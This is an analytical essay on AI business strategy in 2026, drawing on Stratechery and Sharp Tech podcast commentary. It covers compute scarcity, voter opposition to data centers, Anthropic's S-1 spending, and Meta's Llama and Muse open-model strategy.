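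In the June clip, Sharp read a letter from Bill, who asked what would show that the compute shortage was ending and suggested falling profit margins in Google's cloud business. Thompson agreed that margins should fall once there was enough compute. He compared compute to oil, whose price settles at the cost of the most expensive producer that buyers still need. That producer makes almost no profit, while Saudi Arabia, which produces oil cheaply, keeps the difference between the price and its own cost. Google might be in Saudi Arabia's position because of its TPUs. By the same logic, a company with data centers in space would be the expensive producer and the first to lose money when demand weakened.

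### Can local voters slow the race?

The day after the midterm elections, Thompson (2026) argued in *AI on the Ballot* that politics had become the main limit on AI. Labs had been short of compute, then of memory, and nearly of power. He expected companies to solve those shortages by building more, but voters can stop them from building. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas, which has more than a quarter of the US capacity planned for 2030, after promising to halt data center construction there. Her opponent, Greg Abbott, had already declared a moratorium on new permits. Nearly every local measure against data centers passed or was ahead.

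The results fit the polling. *Why does everyone hate data centers?* (Silver, 2026) reported in August that about 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their communities. Thompson had written in May that the only solution was to pay residents off. Paying them might still work, and in November he was careful not to call the opposition permanent.

The show's free notes don't include Sharp's response to the article. In the following week's letter, *2026.46* (Thompson and Sharp, 2026), the Stratechery video was about the article, but Sharp's column was about Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his defiance of Washington, a sign of Sharp's interest in chip policy. His most relevant question is still the one from June about companies cutting their budgets, because a ban on new data centers makes existing ones more valuable only while demand for computing exceeds supply.

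Thompson thought the opposition could help the labs, because of what he had learned from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, on computing to serve its customers, and $9.7 billion, or about 60 cents per dollar, on computing for research and future models. That left a little over 25 cents per dollar for salaries and everything else.

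Anthropic can have an 85 percent margin on its answers and still need enormous sums to stay in business. That margin depends on what customers will pay for today's model, but Anthropic must also fund research to keep up with what OpenAI and Google are building. If it stopped that research, it could report a very large profit for a few months, but customers move to new models so quickly that they would soon be buying a competitor's. By SemiAnalysis's reading, about 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released since April.

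Thompson expected research spending to overtake revenue "sooner rather than later" if nothing restrained it. Revenue had been growing much faster than computing costs, but the gap in growth rates may be closing. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter. At that pace, revenue would grow to about 4.4 times its size in a year, close to the fourfold rise in computing costs over the year to the second quarter.

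If voters block new data centers, no lab can build as many as it would like, so each can spend less without falling behind. Thompson called this great for the labs' finances. But the labs could spend just as much bidding against one another for the existing data centers, and the owners would collect the money. Thompson partly allowed for this, since he expected the labs to remain dependent on the hyperscalers.

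He also thought that investors might already have been through much of the pain. That now looks premature. *Inklings #034* (Siegler, 2026) described technology stocks as in "free fall" by November 21, and blamed the turmoil at Nvidia and the election's effect on fears about AI construction. But demand for chips hadn't collapsed. Nvidia had just reported a $115.8 billion quarter, according to Michael Parekh (2026) in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

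Thompson himself attributed the market's rocky weeks before the election to tightening credit. Tighter credit is especially dangerous when suppliers back their customers' debts, as Broadcom does for Anthropic. Thompson noted that Nvidia was also backing a huge number of neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips. These arrangements make borrowing easier, but one customer's failure can then hurt both its suppliers and their lenders.

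Anthropic is better protected than most because it has raised so much by selling stock, including $93.5 billion in its November listing. SemiAnalysis's Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros expected it to have about $200 billion in cash afterward and thought its commitments were manageable, partly because it can cancel some of them. Still, $200 billion is less than half of the $475 billion minimum that Kahn reported. In June Anthropic's customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business.

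## Why did Meta give its Llama models away, and what should it do now?

Meta gave Llama away because it earns its money from advertising. It had few model sales to lose, and it stood to gain if AI became cheap. Anthropic couldn't do the same without giving away the product its customers pay for. Much of that reasoning still holds in December 2026, but Meta no longer has to be the company that releases the models.

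### The case for free models

Meta offered the first LLaMA to researchers in early 2023, and someone with access leaked it. Sharp and Thompson discussed the leak that March in Sharp Tech's *A Big Week for AI, Closed Source vs. Open Source Development* (2023). Thompson then explained Meta's business case in Stratechery's *Meta Open Sources Another AI Model*. When Meta released Llama 2 in July, Sharp Tech put the article on the reading list for its July 20 episode. The notes for that episode contain only links, so the article is the best guide to Thompson's view at the time.

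Zuckerberg had told investors that Google, Microsoft and Amazon keep much of their infrastructure software to themselves because they rent out computing. Meta had no such business and had already published data center designs through the Open Compute project. Other companies used them, which lowered Meta's costs too. Thompson thought the same logic applied to models.

If Meta spends $10 billion a year running a model and an outside programmer finds a way to run it 5 percent more cheaply, Meta saves $500 million a year. OpenAI could get similar help by releasing its best model, but then anyone could sell that model for less, and OpenAI would probably lose far more than it saved.

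Thompson added that free models help Meta because Facebook and Instagram need a huge supply of content. The models help people make more content, and they will post much of it on Meta's apps. He concluded that Meta could do well without owning the best models, as long as plenty of good ones were available.

A year later Sharp and Thompson returned to the subject in Sharp Tech's *Llama 3.1 and Zuckerberg’s Open Approach, Lessons from the Crowdstrike Mess* (2024). The Sharp Tech reading list included Zuckerberg's letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", in which he complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build on phones and said he didn't want to depend on a competitor again. If Meta has a good model, it doesn't have to pay whatever a rival charges for AI, which is a reason to own a model but not to publish it. Zuckerberg argued for publishing because a model needs many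 outside users to attract the tools and improvements that keep it competitive.

Thompson has little sympathy for the complaint about Apple. In Sharp Tech's *Meta’s Plans to Spend $135 Billion, The ‘AI Bubble’ Bubble?* (January 2026), he said Apple had saved Facebook from its own plan to be a platform for other companies' apps. Apple confined Facebook to being an app on a small screen, where it discovered that people would tolerate, and even prefer, full-screen ads.

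### What "open" left out

Sharp and Thompson usually call Llama open source, as Meta does, but only its weights are open. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code, so that others can study how the model was made and reproduce it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

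Even if Meta had published all the data, Llama's license would have kept it from meeting the standard definition of open source, which forbids discrimination against particular users. Thompson had warned in 2023 that Apple would benefit most from free Meta models, since it could run them on its own devices, and that Amazon could host them for Meta's future competitors. He suggested a license that kept the largest cloud companies from taking the business. Llama 2 was free for most companies, but any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the release had to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse. A startup that passed the limit later could keep using the model.

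This weakens the comparison with Open Compute. Outsiders can adapt Llama or make it run faster, but they can't rebuild it from scratch. Their improved copies don't automatically make Meta's next model better, so Meta still had to do the expensive research itself.

### How Llama 4 went wrong

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Fortune (2026) recalled that Meta later admitted raising its benchmark scores with special versions it hadn't released, and the public version did worse. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, explained the failure in *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He said the team had finished Llama 3 by using up all the research intended for later models. Other labs had kept exploring, so Meta fell behind on reasoning and on mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each fragment of text.

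Thompson thought Llama 2 and 3 were solid and that something then went "totally off the rails". He pointed to the people who had left for the French lab Mistral. But Mistral released its first model in September 2023, seven months before Llama 3, so their departure can't be the whole explanation. Bosworth's account, that Llama 4 failed because Llama 3 was so good, fits the dates better but is also flattering to Meta. The podcast's 2025 Thanksgiving mailbag included "a correction on Llama 4", but the Sharp Tech notes don't include the listener's point.

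Zuckerberg responded by spending heavily. In June 2025 Meta reportedly invested $14.8 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The podcast discussed the deal on June 12, under the heading "AI execution", and the following week covered Meta's talks to hire the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, with an offer that could exceed $1 billion. Friedman and Gross had been frequent guests on Stratechery, so Thompson may not be impartial when he defends the hiring.

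By mid-August, after an excellent earnings report, the podcast was discussing investors' "newfound trust" in Meta, though that trust didn't last long. In late September Meta introduced Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos. Sharp and Thompson had finished recording ninety minutes earlier and came back so that Thompson could "eat his words" about Meta's inability to release products. Thompson liked Vibes, and was less enthusiastic about OpenAI's Sora app when it came out a few days later.

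The public felt the opposite. In *The AI Slop Era Arrives*, that week's letter from Thompson and Sharp, Thompson told readers not to read either of his articles about the apps and wrote of "suddenly significant problems facing Meta". In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he explained that he had underestimated how much people would enjoy videos featuring their friends. It was embarrassing for Meta, of all companies, to miss this. The October 3 episode called the threat to Meta "clearer than ever" and raised "fair questions" about Zuckerberg's leadership. But six months later OpenAI was closing Sora, so Thompson's first impression of the app now looks better than his correction.

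In November, Smith (2025) reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, planned to leave and start a company. LeCun had joined in 2013 and doubted that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could reach human-level intelligence. After the reorganization he answered to Wang, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025). The podcast called his departure "the right outcome for both sides". Thompson later said LeCun was a legend but "totally the wrong person for Meta", because language models, whatever their limits, were already good enough to improve Meta's ads.

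### "A stupid normie question"

By July 2026 Thompson had concluded that Meta's AI spending was sound but that Zuckerberg was explaining it badly, so he wrote an article as a script for Zuckerberg's next call with investors. Sharp opened with the article on July 10, in Sharp Tech's *Meta and Its Messaging Problem, The XBOX Reset, Q&A on Token Costs* (2026). He liked it but noticed that the format was a criticism of Zuckerberg, since Thompson was "basically doing his job for him". He then asked what Thompson would say if he had to argue that Meta had misplayed the last two years.

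Thompson didn't really try. He said it was hard to know what happens inside a company, went through the problems with Llama 4, and soon went back to defending the spending. His best argument was that advertising can tolerate mistakes. A company whose ads work 0.2 percent of the time may have the best ad system in the world. At that rate, a thousand ads get two responses. If a better model gets a third, advertisers have 50 percent more responses to pay for, even though 997 ads still fail. A lab that sells software to businesses can't be wrong nearly that often.

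Thompson thinks Zuckerberg is vaguely embarrassed by this business and would rather run a platform, which is why he spent so much on virtual reality headsets. Now Zuckerberg was promoting AI as a way to be more productive, although most people open Instagram to be entertained. Sharp read out Zuckerberg's first post on X since 2023, which advertised a cheap coding model called Muse Spark 1.1, and said he didn't fully understand it. (The labels on the Sharp Tech video attribute these words to Thompson, but Thompson then credits Sharp with noticing how long Zuckerberg had been silent.) Thompson thought Meta was right to build the model, because coding skills also help its image generator make ads, but he called it "asinine" for Meta to present itself as a coding company.

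Thompson also praised Zuckerberg for persisting in the right direction despite obstacles he had mostly created himself. Sharp objected that this wasn't always true. Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and glasses, "was the wrong direction", and Meta had even renamed itself after the metaverse. The objection is almost certainly Sharp's, because the video attributes it to the interviewer and it leads straight into his self-described "stupid normie question". It's a good objection, since Thompson had said minutes earlier that none of the hardware spending made sense. If Zuckerberg persisted with headsets when he was wrong, his persistence with AI isn't evidence that he's right.

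Sharp asked what investors would prefer Meta to do with the money. Thompson said they wanted it to collect its profits and perhaps buy back shares. He compared Meta to a writer who copies Stratechery instead of finding their own subject. He said Zuckerberg insists on entering OpenAI and Anthropic's dangerous market although he has a much larger one of his own. Sharp recalled that Meta had spent billions on researchers only a year earlier. Thompson said the spending was fine, but Sharp objected to the theory behind it, that Meta would build leading models and a "personal super intelligence" for everyone. Thompson thought Meta might get there eventually because it has so much personal data, but said Zuckerberg couldn't present that as the vision.

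A real company couldn't separate its message from its spending this neatly, because what Zuckerberg says Meta is building affects whom he hires and what they work on. Thompson partly admitted this when he said that what he wanted Zuckerberg to say was "downstream of what I want him to believe".

In the part of the video after the free preview, Sharp quoted the article's claim that AI makes "every pixel monetizable" and that the technology already exists. He asked whether, if so, Meta needed to spend every last dollar. Thompson gave the example of a celebrity photographed with a Birkin handbag. A model could identify the bag, sellers could bid for the right to link to it, and a user could tap to buy one. He conceded that nobody could yet do this for billions of people, and said the investment was meant to make that possible.

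He was also happy for Meta to build more computing capacity than it needs and rent out the surplus. Sharp asked him why that would impose discipline, then answered the question himself. Once another company is paying for the chips, Meta's own teams have to show they can earn more with them. If an outside customer pays $3 an hour for a chip and a new feature would earn only $2, Meta should keep renting the chip to the customer. This works while chips are scarce, but in a glut the outside price falls and almost any project can earn more than that.

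### Does advertising justify $135 billion?

Sharp and Thompson had already argued in January about how much Meta planned to spend. Thompson noted that the top of Meta's planned range for 2026, $135 billion, was about all the cash he expected the business to generate that year. He pointed to GEM, Meta's model for choosing ads, which improves with more computing power, and said even a gain of 1 to 5 percent was enormous for a company with $200 billion in revenue.

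On those figures, 5 percent is $10 billion a year. If the equipment lasts five years on average, one year's purchases of $135 billion work out to $27 billion a year. AI would have to raise revenue by about 13.5 percent to cover that, before electricity and salaries. That isn't absurd for a company that expected its revenue to grow by up to 30 percent in the next quarter, but about four points of that growth came from a weaker dollar, and some came from showing people more ads.

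Sharp accepted that AI helped Meta's ads but doubted that the company needed to spend $130 billion to get the benefit. He had come to respect Apple more for renting its AI from Google. He called his skepticism "a vote of confidence in the moat" around Instagram and Facebook, and he expected that moat to last even if computing changed. Thompson answered that by the time Meta knew whether AI threatened its existence, it would be too late to start. They jokingly agreed to settle the argument in 2036.

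### Are the Muse models open?

In April 2026 Wang's new lab at Meta released its first model, Muse Spark, but kept the weights private. Zuckerberg promised that the family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). On August 10 Meta released Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, under the Apache 2.0 license, which has few restrictions, according to Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that America needed an answer to China's open models.

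The larger release came on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Its license has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use it for free. Like Llama's license, this one evidently doesn't give everyone the same rights.

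Thompson had called for something like this in July, when he wrote in Stratechery that the US needed to enable open alternatives to Chinese models. In October he wrote in a summary on Stratechery's *Meta AI* page that Meta was partnering with Apple "to everyone's surprise", though he had argued in a 2023 article that the two companies were natural partners in open models, however much they disliked each other. The show's free notes don't record what Sharp thought of the release.

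Meta also now has an answer to Sharp, who asked in January what the product was. In September it launched Muse, an agent that does errands for its users and can connect to their Instagram and Facebook accounts. Zuckerberg said in Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* that Meta would eventually take a small cut of the transactions. Thompson, who in July had ruled out a personal assistant as Meta's vision, wrote after the company's next earnings report that investors who believed in Muse "must support Meta's spending on compute".

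That is a reasonable change of mind now that the product exists, but it also assumes that Muse can pay for itself. Meta gives each user up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, a week for free. If a million tokens cost Meta 10 cents to process, someone who used the whole allowance would cost it $520 a year. Few people will use that much, but those who do will need to buy a lot through Muse for Meta to cover the cost.

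### What remains of the case in December 2026?

Meta held the American lead in open models for seven weeks at most. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, the best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind. The best overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Still, in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimated in October that Meta's Muse Spark Open and other new releases had roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models.

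Meta is still protected against high prices, but much of that protection now comes from other companies. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that by August, Kimi K3 and another Chinese model could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Meta rents models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so cheap alternatives help it bargain. Bosworth still wants Meta to have its own competitive model for the same purpose. He has a point, because although nobody can take back weights that Meta has downloaded, a supplier can keep its next model private, as Meta itself did in April.

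Meta now has less reason to hope that outsiders will improve its models. Programmers who want the best open model will start with Kimi, and their adaptations of it do little for Muse. Meta still benefits from free software that runs many companies' models faster, but it would have that software even if it released no models. Giving models away may also cost Meta more than it did in 2023, because it began selling access to Muse in July and could lose some of those customers to a free copy.

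Thompson's argument about content has held up best, and it doesn't require Meta to lead. People can fill Instagram with pictures and videos made with anybody's models. Meta can reasonably keep releasing models it has trained for its ads and for Muse, since it has already paid most of the cost. Training a much larger one just to overtake Amazon or Moonshot would be hard to justify.
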